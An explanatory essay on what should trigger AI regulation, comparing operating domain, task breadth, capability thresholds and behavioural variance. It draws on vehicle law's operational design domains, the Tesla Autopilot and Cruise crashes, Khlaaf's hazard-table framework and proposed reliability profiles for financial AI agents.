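# What should bring an AI system under regulation: its operating domain, its breadth of tasks or its measured behaviour

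## What a regulatory trigger is and how to judge one

A regulatory trigger is the condition in a law that determines whether a duty applies to an AI system, a model or a company. The duty may be to test a product before sale, publish an audit, report accidents or notify the government of a large training run. Legislators have to decide who owes the duty before they decide what it requires, because even a well-drafted safety requirement has no effect on a system it does not cover.

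Lawyers treat the question of what triggers regulation as part of a law's scope of application. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides scope into what a law regulates, whom, where and from when. For AI, what to regulate is the hardest part, because the term covers programs that play games, predict protein structures, write text and diagnose eye disease, and their risks have little in common. Schuett judged existing definitions of AI far too broad and vague to use in a law. Many compare machines with human intelligence, a concept that is itself disputed. He proposed that, instead of using the term "AI", legislators define scope by the sources of risk: how a system is made, what people use it for, and what it can do. Use and ability remain the main competing criteria today, though laws in force often rely on something easier to count.

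### Models, systems and who answers for them

A model is the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the architecture that determines how a computer combines them. A system is a model plus the interface and other parts that make it usable, such as stored instructions, a searchable database or an output filter. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) proposed this distinction in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* after screening 896 academic papers and reading more than 80 regulatory and policy documents, in which they found the two terms ambiguous and inconsistently used. The distinction matters when assigning blame, because one model can be used in many systems. Sun and colleagues cite the case of AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot application, in which a court convicted the developers of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying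 model because parts they had added to the system had caused it to produce the material.

The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. A software firm that sells a hiring tool is a provider, the employer who buys it is a deployer, and a company that builds a tool for its own use is both. The provider knows how it trained the model but may know little about how customers use it, while the deployer knows how the system is used but rarely sees its inner workings.

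### Thresholds, proxies and the speed limit

Many triggers are numerical thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule" that compares a quantity with a set value, so that whoever exceeds the value faces more scrutiny. American law has many thresholds. For example, banks with $250 billion or more in assets count as systemically important and get closer supervision from the Federal Reserve, while businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain federal record-keeping duties. A trigger can also be a description without a number, such as "used to select job applicants".

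Bommasani and colleagues distinguish what ought to attract scrutiny from what a regulator can measure. A legislator may care about the chance that a model will help somebody attack a power grid, but no instrument can measure that chance. Legislators therefore use a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure, in place of the risk. Some error is unavoidable, because the proxy follows the risk only loosely and the threshold is a single point, while most risks rise gradually.

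The standard example of a rule that fits its purpose imperfectly is a speed limit, which *The Governance Misspecification Problem* takes from the legal theorist Frederick Schauer. A 55-mile-an-hour limit is meant to make people drive safely. It is over-inclusive, meaning that it catches harmless conduct, such as a careful driver doing 60 on an empty, dry road. It is also under-inclusive, meaning that it misses harmful conduct, such as driving at 50 through fog on ice. An instruction to "drive safely" would match the purpose exactly, but drivers would have to guess what it allowed and police officers would argue over it. The speed limit survives because people can follow it and officers can enforce it.

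AI legislators face the same trade-off. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, find that specific rules give companies more certainty and cost less to enforce but go out of date quickly, while broad principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly explains that triggers based on computing power, revenue or spending are popular because, though imperfect, they are easy for regulators to administer and let companies predict whether they will be covered. Every usable trigger is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive to some degree, so showing that a particular trigger has either fault does little to settle whether it is a good one. That depends on how large its errors are, whether it covers too much or too little, and who bears the consequences.

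### Six criteria

Several authors have listed what a good trigger needs. Schuett derives his list from constitutional principles such as proportionality and legal certainty. Bommasani and colleagues add practical concerns, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists the features that make a metric useful to a regulator. The lists overlap heavily, and six criteria cover most of their content.

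The first test of a trigger is whether it tracks the harm the regulation is meant to prevent, because a trigger that tracks the wrong thing has little other merit. Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to start from their purpose. If they want to spare start-ups, a test of headcount or revenue makes sense; if they fear misuse of a particular skill, they should look at how models score on tests of it; if they fear large-scale disruption, they should count users. Numerical measures can still miss high-stakes systems. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives the example of software that allocates organs for transplant, which may need very little computing power even though the outcomes are grave and patients can hardly opt out.

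A trigger must also be measurable before harm occurs. Before training a model, a developer can estimate how much compute it will take, but the developer can test the model only once it exists and count its users only after release. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a regulator can hardly expect a developer to have handled its training data in a certain way if the developer learns only after release that the rule applied.

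When outsiders cannot verify a trigger, they cannot tell who is breaking the law, as New York City's Local Law 144 shows. Since July 2023 it has required employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and post it online. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for instance because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The researchers could not say how many of the others were breaking the law, since an employer with no audit might have no tool or might have decided that its tool did not count, a condition they called "null compliance". Two employers could use the same model and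 have different legal duties, depending on how each described its hiring process.

The trigger may not be the only problem. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", citing mishandled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. A more active agency would probably have found more violations, but it would still have needed to examine how each employer made its decisions to know which employers the law covered.

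A trigger should also be judged by whether a company can escape it without making its product any safer, which is sometimes possible even when the trigger is perfectly visible. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* cites the 1967 treaty that barred the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so they were never in orbit within the meaning of the treaty. Heim and Koessler see a similar weakness in triggers tied to one benchmark (a standard set of test questions), because a developer might adjust its model's score to stay below the threshold while changing little else.

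A trigger burdens the regulator as well as companies, and the size of the burden depends on the duties it imposes. Heim and Koessler recommend pairing crude proxies with light, provisional duties, such as notification, and reserving heavy or final duties for measures that track the risk more closely. On this view, a trigger that often misclassifies systems can be acceptable if it only requires a form, but intolerable if it keeps a product off the market.

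The remaining criterion is durability as technology changes. In 1992 the United States Congress passed a law on home music recording, expecting digital tape recorders to be in every household soon. The law's key definition excluded recordings on computer hard drives. Portable MP3 players arrived instead, and a federal appeals court held that the law did not cover an early one, the Rio, because it copied its files from a hard drive. The court acknowledged that its reading would gut the statute. In a current parallel, *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing AI compute thresholds all count the operations used to train a model and attach no duty to those used to run it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want regulators to be able to replace a metric altogether as well as change its value.

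These criteria conflict. Heim and Koessler observe that the metrics most closely tied to risk are usually the hardest to measure. Much of the dispute over AI triggers is about how much looser a match to risk legislators should accept to get a number that anyone can check.

### The candidates

One possible trigger is the operating domain, the setting and purpose in which people use a system. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses works roughly this way. Engineers use a stricter, related term, "operational design domain", for the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work properly. The term was originally applied to self-driving vehicles. Another possible trigger is task breadth, or generality, which is the range of distinct tasks a system can perform competently. A third is a capability threshold, which adds duties or safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of tested ability.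 Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and company size serve as substitutes where direct measurement is hard.

The last candidate is behavioural variance, which is how much a system's behaviour differs between repeated runs, reworded inputs, settings or versions. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes a scheme close to this, in which a public authority sets a tolerable probability of failure for a stated range of inputs and a statistical test checks whether the system stays within that limit.

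Capability concerns what a system can do, and variance concerns how consistently it behaves. They are easy to confuse because both are measured by testing. Two systems might each succeed half the time on a set of 100 tasks, but one always completes the same 50 and fails the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task at each attempt. A test of average success gives both 50 per cent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of outcome consistency that runs from 0 to 1. On this measure the first system scores 1 and the second, given enough repeats, scores close to 0. A user could learn to work around the first system's failures. Rabanser and colleagues also tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which includes consistency among other qualities.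 Lawmakers therefore cannot assume that a test of capability also measures variance, or the reverse.

### Five test systems

Five imagined systems help to pull the candidates apart.

A robotaxi carries paying passengers within one city, with no human driver. It does nothing except drive. The company that built it also operates it, and a failure can kill someone within seconds.

A classifier scores job applications, and a recruiter uses the scores to decide whom to interview. A vendor built it for that purpose and sells it to many employers. Training it took little computing power. The main risk is that it unfairly rejects applicants, who may never learn that software was involved.

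A general chatbot can be used for nearly the same job. Its provider sells it for writing, coding and answering questions, and has never advertised it for recruitment. An employer pastes in a hundred applications and asks for the ten best. The stakes for the applicants are the same as with the classifier, but the employer, as deployer, chose the purpose, and the system can do thousands of other things.

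A biological design model only proposes protein sequences that might carry out a desired function, so it would do badly on any broad test of ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that systems trained on certain kinds of data may have dangerous capabilities in one area despite poor general scores. Here, the worry is that someone could use the model's designs to make a toxin or a pathogen more harmful.

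The fifth system is a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, which its developer has never released. Employees use it to write code and run experiments towards the next model. It has no customers, and people outside the company may not know it exists. The possible harms include theft of the model, unnoticed errors that pass into its successor, and unauthorised actions on the company's own computers.

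## The operational design domain in vehicle safety

Of the five test systems, only the robotaxi belongs to an industry with an established way of stating where its products work, the operational design domain (ODD). The standard definition comes from J3016, a classification of driving automation by the engineering standards body SAE International. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the European Union's conditions for approving driverless vehicles, uses almost the same words. It defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given ADS is specifically designed to function". An ADS, or automated driving system, is the hardware and software that do the driving. The regulation's examples of these conditions are limits of environment, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

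Driving also has a technical term, the "dynamic driving task". It covers everything a driver does from moment to moment (steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to events on it) but not choosing the destination.

J3016 grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5 according to how much of this task the system performs. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road throughout. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system can stop the vehicle safely by itself, so nobody has to be ready to take over, but it drives only inside its ODD. A Level 5 system would have no such limit.

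An operational design domain (ODD) belongs to a feature of a car rather than to the whole car, so one car might have separate ODDs for its motorway and parking features. A draft text for the United Nations' guidance on automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, defines the term this way.

### The parts of a domain

Two taxonomies, PAS 1883 (British Standards Institution, 2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023), set out what an ODD should cover. Both divide the conditions into three categories. Scenery covers stationary features such as road types, junctions, bridges and roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne dust or smoke, light and the quality of data connections. Dynamic elements are the surrounding traffic and the vehicle's own speed. Romanova (2024), in *Elements of Legislation for Artificial Intelligence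 Systems*, quotes the British institution's reason for defining an ODD, which it calls "informed safety". The institution says that users should know what a vehicle can and cannot do, and that defining the ODD is the first step towards telling them.

A short ODD for the imagined robotaxi might look like this, with figures invented for the purpose.

| Condition | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
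|---|---|---|
| Area | 80 square kilometres of mapped city | The airport, the port, any unmapped street |
| Roads | Paved public roads with a limit of 50 km/h or less | Motorways and level crossings |
| Weather | Dry, or rain up to 10 mm an hour, with 150 m visibility | Snow, ice, standing water |
| Light | Daylight, and night on lit streets | Unlit streets after dark |
| Own speed | Up to 50 km/h | Anything faster |
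| Traffic | Cars, cyclists, pedestrians, emergency vehicles | Parades and street markets |
| Connection | A working link to a remote operator | Loss of the link |

Some of these limits are much easier to apply than others, and a limit gives no protection if neither the vehicle nor its operator can tell when it has been crossed. The car can compare its position with a map and estimate visibility from its sensors. Black ice is hard for both cameras and people to see, so the operator would probably have to withdraw the fleet whenever the forecast made ice likely.

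An ODD describes the conditions in which a vehicle operates, so nothing in the table concerns why anyone is travelling. The EU's AI Act relies instead on a system's "intended purpose", which describes its use.

### From declaration to safe stop

Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, the manufacturer, not the authority, sets the conditions and boundaries of the operational design domain (ODD) and describes them in its application for approval. It also sets the criteria for judging how much risk remains inside that domain, taking account of any available data on accidents and the performance of careful human drivers. The regulation counts a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. The manufacturer's choice of domain therefore also determines which human driving the vehicle is compared with. A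 robotaxi confined to slow streets in mild weather has to match human drivers on those streets in that weather. Comparing it with a national average that includes icy country roads would make it look safer by comparison. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), published by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, similarly warns against simple comparisons between automated and human driving and asks for like-for-like measures.

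Testers then run the system through scenarios drawn from its domain. Some are everyday situations, some are rare and dangerous, such as low sun dazzling a camera, and some involve a broken component. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets detailed rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. Testers place an object in the car's path behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps and in the middle of a parking space. The car must stop before reaching the object and may continue once they remove it. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, as specified by the manufacturer. The manufacturer also selects the relevant scenarios according to the system's ODD, so a system meant only for flat car parks needs no ramp test. The approval authority can, however, demand further scenarios from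 within the domain.

Tests like these can mislead even when they cover every condition on the list. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a system that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs will report 94 per cent accuracy, while one who reverses the numbers will report 86. At the actual ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, about three to four, accuracy is 90.7 per cent. Both testers included both animals, but in the wrong proportions. An ODD also leaves out proportions. The robotaxi's table allows rain and darkness but does not show how many of its journeys will take place in the rain at night, and a pass rate means little without that information. Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to the conditions in the ODD, and demonstrates the method for a train that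 must detect obstacles on the track.

Even when the test scenarios are in the right proportions, rare events remain a problem because there is little data from which to build scenarios for them. The ITF adds that manufacturers may tune their systems to a known set of tests, the same weakness that Heim and Koessler found in triggers tied to a single benchmark. The ITF recommends that authorities keep updating the scenarios and randomise them.

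Once on the road, the car itself must monitor the boundary of its domain. The European Commission's 2022 regulation lists conditions that the system must recognise: rain and snow, time of day, light, fog and mist, road markings, the category of road and, where it applies, the geographical area. The system must detect when a condition no longer holds and anticipate leaving the domain. The robotaxi might, for example, decline a trip to the airport instead of stopping at the last permitted street. Under the valet-parking rules, the trip may continue if a positioning error briefly shows the car outside its ODD and a later reading shows it back inside.

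A vehicle's response at the boundary of its operating domain depends on whether there is a driver. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways with a person in the driver's seat. The system issues a "transition demand" asking the driver to take control before a known boundary, such as the motorway exit, or after an unexpected event, such as missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. Any film or game on the car's own screens must then stop. If the driver does not respond, the system carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which reduces the danger as far as it can and may stop the car.

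The robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it must begin the manoeuvre immediately. EU rules require it to slow to a stop in the safest possible place, signal what it is doing and warn the remote operator if there is one. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared unless something serious has failed. Stopping from 50 km/h at that rate takes about three and a half seconds and 24 metres. The remote operator can request the stop and help afterwards but may not drive the car. The car can set off again only after its own checks or a human operator has confirmed that the cause has gone.

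Such a stop can itself create hazards. Sudden heavy rain across the city could put every robotaxi outside its weather limit within minutes. A hundred cars all looking for somewhere to stop would cause a traffic problem that no test of a single car would reveal.

### What the law uses as its trigger

Vehicle law usually applies when a system takes over the driving task, while the ODD limits what an approval permits. If the ODD instead determined which vehicles the law covered, a company could avoid duties by changing the ODD it had set, a problem the law mostly avoids. The legal texts support this account fairly well, with one large exception in the EU.

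The definition of an automated driving system in J3016 supports the same conclusion. As the ITF reproduces it, the term covers any system that can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, whether or not it is limited to a specific ODD, so a system that meets this definition still counts if its maker confines it to one suburb.

UN Regulation 157 was the first international rule for such systems in traffic. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations records 57 parties to it. It applies to systems that control the car for extended periods without further input from the driver. Once active, the system must perform the driving task and manage every situation, including its own failures. But the regulators also wrote part of the operating domain into the text. The system may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier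 between opposing traffic. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the original speed limit of 60 km/h to 130 km/h, and the new limit is part of the definition of a lane-keeping system. Within that limit, each manufacturer declares its own maximum speed, and the system must choose a lower one when the weather or its sensors require it.

Driver assistance falls under a separate rule, UN Regulation 171. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the driver remains responsible for controlling the vehicle and must expect the system to miss some environmental conditions. Which set of rules applies therefore depends on whether the person or the system is driving, and both sets contain requirements.

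The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets an explicit trigger for regulation in Great Britain, called the "self-driving test". A vehicle satisfies the test if its maker intends one of its features to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody, in the vehicle or elsewhere, is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government then authorises the vehicle, specifying the locations and circumstances in which each feature may drive. An "authorised self-driving entity" must answer for the vehicle's behaviour. According to the ITF, this can be the manufacturer, the software designer or a joint venture of the two. In June 2025 the government announced that it would allow pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and put the act fully into effect in the second half of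 2027.

California has a permit system with much the same structure. Its vehicle code covers technology that can drive a car without active physical control or monitoring by a person. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for tests with a safety driver, another for tests without one and a third for public deployment. A company that applies to deploy must identify its ODD and certify that its cars cannot drive autonomously outside it. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately licenses passenger services.

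California's trigger depends heavily on how a company describes its product. Tesla told the department that its "Full Self-Driving" software was a Level 2 system because the driver had to supervise it. The department at first accepted that the permit rules did not apply, but told Tesla in January 2022 that it was reconsidering. Software can steer through a whole city and still count as assistance if the maker assigns supervision to a human. New York's hiring law gave employers the same latitude.

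China also uses the level of automation. Its mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, new vehicle types must comply from 1 July 2027 and all types from 1 July 2028.

The exception is the EU's 2022 regulation, where the domain helps determine which vehicles are covered. It applies to fully automated vehicles in three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, carrying them along a fixed route between two points, and valet parking. The robotaxi fits the first use, but a driverless car designed to take anyone anywhere in Europe would fit none of them. The March 2026 amendment goes further for valet parking, which the European Commission now defines as parking "within an operational design domain" rather than in predefined parking facilities.

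A manufacturer outside the scope of this regulation is still regulated, because European authorities must test and approve a vehicle before anyone may sell it, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes. A manufacturer that defines its vehicle out of the three uses loses a route to market, so it has much less reason to do so. Even with approval under the special scheme for driverless vehicles, manufacturers may register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year in the EU. The Commission decided in 2026 to lift that cap first for valet parking, but it still applies to the robotaxi's category. Member states can also still regulate driverless traffic and local transport services, so European approval alone does not entitle the robotaxi to operate in a particular city.

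US federal law has no comparable approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and Sidley noted in March 2026 that no federal regulation specifically covered automated driving systems. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 assistance. The duty depends on the kind of system and applies whether or not the car was inside its ODD. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would extend NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the states' differing rules with a federal framework.

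### The global rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties, but both have the same technical core. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries that may rely on self-certification, such as the United States, and UN Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve each vehicle type and recognise one another's approvals.

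Neither text had changed the law everywhere by December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft of Regulation 185 on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object by the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation takes effect only in countries that write it into national law. In January, NHTSA asked the public in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) whether the draft would conflict with existing American standards. Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations, although the text might still influence what American regulators accept as evidence of safety.

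These rules come closest to combining a trigger based on control with a limit based on the domain. Siddartha Khastgir, an engineer who heads safe autonomy research at the University of Warwick, calls them "use-case agnostic" in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). They cover robotaxis, delivery vans and motorway features, provided that the system performs the whole driving task. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer from a vehicle-security company, describes how the rules separate features that need a person ready to take over from those that do not. The manufacturer must then describe the operational design domain, including geographical limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic.

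Most of the assessment rests on the manufacturer's "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk in its domain. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on this argument, on the company's safety management and on monitoring after sale than on strict tests with pass marks. This approach suits rules that let each manufacturer define its own domain, since one fixed test could hardly fit both a parking feature and a motorway lorry. It also makes the assessment depend heavily on the skill of the officials who read the argument.

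The officials will lack a common vocabulary for a while. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists the working group's plans, which include a taxonomy for describing ODDs that the first version left out. Any manufacturer can use ISO 34503, but until the UN rules settle on common terms, two companies could describe the same streets differently, and an authority would have trouble comparing their claims.

### A crash outside the domain

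On 1 March 2019 a lorry pulled across a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, and a Tesla Model 3 drove under its trailer at 69 miles an hour, killing the Tesla's driver. About ten seconds earlier he had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 assistance system. Neither he nor the car braked or swerved. Tesla had designed the system's steering function for limited-access roads, where vehicles do not cross from the side, but the software let him use it on this highway, which had cross traffic.

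The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded in 2020 that the crash was probably caused by the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also found that Tesla had contributed by failing to restrict the system to the conditions for which it was designed, and criticised NHTSA for having no method of checking that manufacturers built in such restrictions. The board had recommended these restrictions in 2017, after a similar fatal crash elsewhere in Florida. Tesla replied that operational limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is suitable to use it.

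Tesla's argument follows from the trigger for regulation. If the law treats the human as the driver, it is natural to make the human responsible for keeping the system within its operational design domain too. But assistance good enough to be useful also encourages people to stop watching, so the product weakens the attention of the person who has to notice the domain's boundary. EU rules require an automated driving system to recognise that boundary and respond to it. The Tesla could perform much of the same steering and braking without that duty because it was classed as driver assistance.

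In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that added alerts and checks, including some for use away from controlled-access highways, but did not confine the steering function to those highways.

### A failure inside the domain

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had permits to run driverless cars in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet.

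Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the technical cause, reported in January 2024 that the software had misjudged where the pedestrian was and classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact, but in this case it should have stayed where it was. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. The Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, judging the cars unsafe for public operation and accusing the company of misrepresenting their safety. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles that November.

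Cruise was allowed to drive on that street, at that hour and in that weather, so a perfect boundary monitor would have made no difference. The safety manoeuvre caused the second injury. The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires a driverless vehicle that has been in an accident to aim to stop and then to reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stationary state that reduces the risk of a crash. Moving out of traffic is often a sensible way to reach that condition, but it was unsafe here because there was a person under the car, which the software had failed to identify.

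Cruise could not have solved the problem by narrowing the ODD either. The crash involved a pedestrian, a human driver and a city street, and excluding any of these would have left the robotaxis almost nowhere to drive in San Francisco.

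## Operational design domains for AI systems other than vehicles

Engineers can write an operational design domain (ODD) for a robotaxi because they know which conditions make driving harder and can measure most of them. Several authors want to extend the idea to other AI systems, including language models that can draft both contracts and poems. Heidy Khlaaf set out the argument in detail in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which the security firm Trail of Bits published in March 2023 and which appeared on a preprint server in June 2026.

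### Khlaaf's argument

Khlaaf begins by observing that AI developers often call a system safe if it does what its makers want, whereas safety engineers ask whom it might harm even when it does. An automated car, for example, must move into the correct lane before a turn, but it could do so every time and still cause crashes. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if another road user would have to brake, speed up or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared.

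Safety engineers define risk as the severity of a hazard combined with its probability, and both depend on where people use the system. A language model that invents a reference does little damage in a pub quiz but a lot in a court filing. A risk score for a model with no stated use would have to average over settings that nobody has listed.

Khlaaf argues that careful construction cannot replace this assessment. Hardware makers know how often a part fails, and makers of safety-critical software follow strict development methods that lower the chance of a design fault. Neither approach works well for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

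General models such as GPT-3 and Claude came to market without a defined domain and have too many possible applications for anyone to assess them all. Khlaaf concludes that assessors should take one intended use at a time, write an ODD for it and look for risks within that domain. If the same risk appears in several uses, they should assess it in each, since its source and consequences may differ.

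Khlaaf's precedent is aircraft certification. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves a particular design against specific airworthiness requirements, and nobody has a standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf argues that it would be equally unproductive to insist on first solving the evaluation of general models for every conceivable task. The comparison supports assessing something specific, but it does not show that this must be a use. A type certificate covers a design, and airlines may then use the aircraft to carry passengers or cargo, so the same precedent could support licensing models instead of uses.

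The premise that risk depends on use also fits some harms better than others. It fits the imagined hiring classifier, whose harm comes from how a recruiter uses it to make decisions. A thief who copies the unreleased frontier model will ignore the uses its developer specified, and someone who wants a toxin will ignore the biological design model's ODD, so the premise fits those harms less well. Khlaaf's framework can record such hazards, but narrowing the intended use does little to reduce them.

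### Five categories and a table of hazards

Khlaaf's ODD has five categories, each with subcategories that assessors can extend. One of the paper's examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data did not properly represent some groups, so it may miss cancers on darker skin.

| Category | What it covers | Entry for the skin classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, such as health, law or finance | Human health |
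| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including data labellers, human reviewers and the people whom the data describe | End user |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm arises, such as a sensor, the source code or the interface | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, caste, language and other grounds of discrimination | Race |
| Assets | What the organisation must protect, such as data, computing power, money and staff | Data |

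The category for users lists nine roles that a human reviewer might have, from correcting the model to being a "warm body". Khlaaf included them because companies often cite a human in the loop as proof of safety without deciding what that person should do.

Assessors work through combinations of these categories and add a row to a table for each hazard they find. The row records the hazard's source, the event that sets it off, an entry for each category and the likely effects. It also has a hazard risk index, adapted from an American military standard, which pairs one of four levels of severity with one of five levels of frequency. The skin classifier scores 2B, meaning a critical harm that will probably occur. The assessors then propose a remedy, score the hazard again and repeat until no unacceptable risks remain.

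Frequency is the weak part of the index. Khlaaf leaves how to estimate likelihood outside the paper's scope and says that it needs new techniques from machine learning and social science. Two assessors could therefore agree on every hazard and its severity and still disagree about which to fix first.

Khlaaf's ODD also serves a different purpose from a vehicle's. A robotaxi's ODD sets limits, and the car must detect when it crosses them, whereas assessors use "race" in the hazard table to decide where to look for harm. That category limits the system's use only if the developer adds a restriction, such as using the classifier only on skin tones for which it has been shown to work. The five categories are a useful checklist, but someone has to define the boundaries before software can monitor them.

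### What a trigger would need

Khlaaf proposed a method of assessing risk, not a law. To use it to decide which systems to regulate, legislators would have to specify which uses, or which scores on the hazard index, create legal duties, since every system has some hazards. They would also have to decide whether the provider or the deployer writes the ODD, and how to treat systems that have none. Otherwise, a company could avoid regulation by never writing one. Vehicle law can fall back on the driving task, but general AI has no single equivalent task, so the law might have to bar systems without an ODD from certain uses or presume that they are covered.

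Trail of Bits proposed the idea as policy in June 2023, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for comments on AI accountability. The firm's main argument was that there can be "no AI accountability or regulation without a defined context". It said that auditors should check a system against specific claims about what it is supposed to do, and that narrow benchmarks are a poor substitute. It also said that legislatures and regulators should decide how much risk is acceptable in each context. Those decisions would settle which scores matter, but would leave open who writes the ODD.

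The firm also opposed a general licensing scheme for AI. It argued that AI systems contain no unique software components that would justify one, and that a broad definition would cover much ordinary software. It wanted AI rules to follow those of the sector where people use the system, with licences only for safety-critical applications. The argument about components has less force against a licence based on what a model can do, because two programs with similar components can differ enormously in ability.

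NTIA (2024) recommended independent evaluations, and consequences for companies that impose unacceptable risks or make unfounded claims. An ODD would help evaluators identify unfounded claims, because they can show that a claim is unfounded only if it is specific enough to test.

### Profiles for financial agents

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) offers something closer to a form that a regulator could read. It covers agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. For each agent, the bank or insurer claims that the agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, within a stated operational design domain (ODD), for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. Hsu and colleagues borrowed the ODD from automated driving but judged it insufficient by itself, because an agent can do far more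 than a vehicle that carries passengers between two points.

The operational design domain in this scheme covers the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. The draft lists 52 candidate use cases, from mortgage origination to insurance claims. Autonomy runs from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without anyone's approval at the time. Actions fall into twelve classes, graded largely by how hard they are to undo.

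One example profile describes an agent that sorts alerts about possible money laundering among a bank's retail customers. It may read case data, draft an account of the suspicious activity and recommend an outcome, which an analyst must approve. It may not close a case, freeze an account or contact a customer. Its operational design domain includes two patterns of laundering and excludes others, such as sanctions evasion. The claim lapses after a month, or sooner if the bank materially changes the model, the tools or the controls.

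Hsu and colleagues also give the status U, for "unprofiled", to any agent without a specified ODD. The institution must then correct the omission, suspend the agent or document its decision to accept a high risk. If the logs show that analysts approve everything by reflex, the agent moves up to a more autonomous tier regardless of its settings. A rule based on observed behaviour would have helped with New York's hiring law, which left employers to judge how much weight their own tools carried in decisions.

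The scheme is still a proposal, but it might fill a gap in American bank supervision. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on model risk management.

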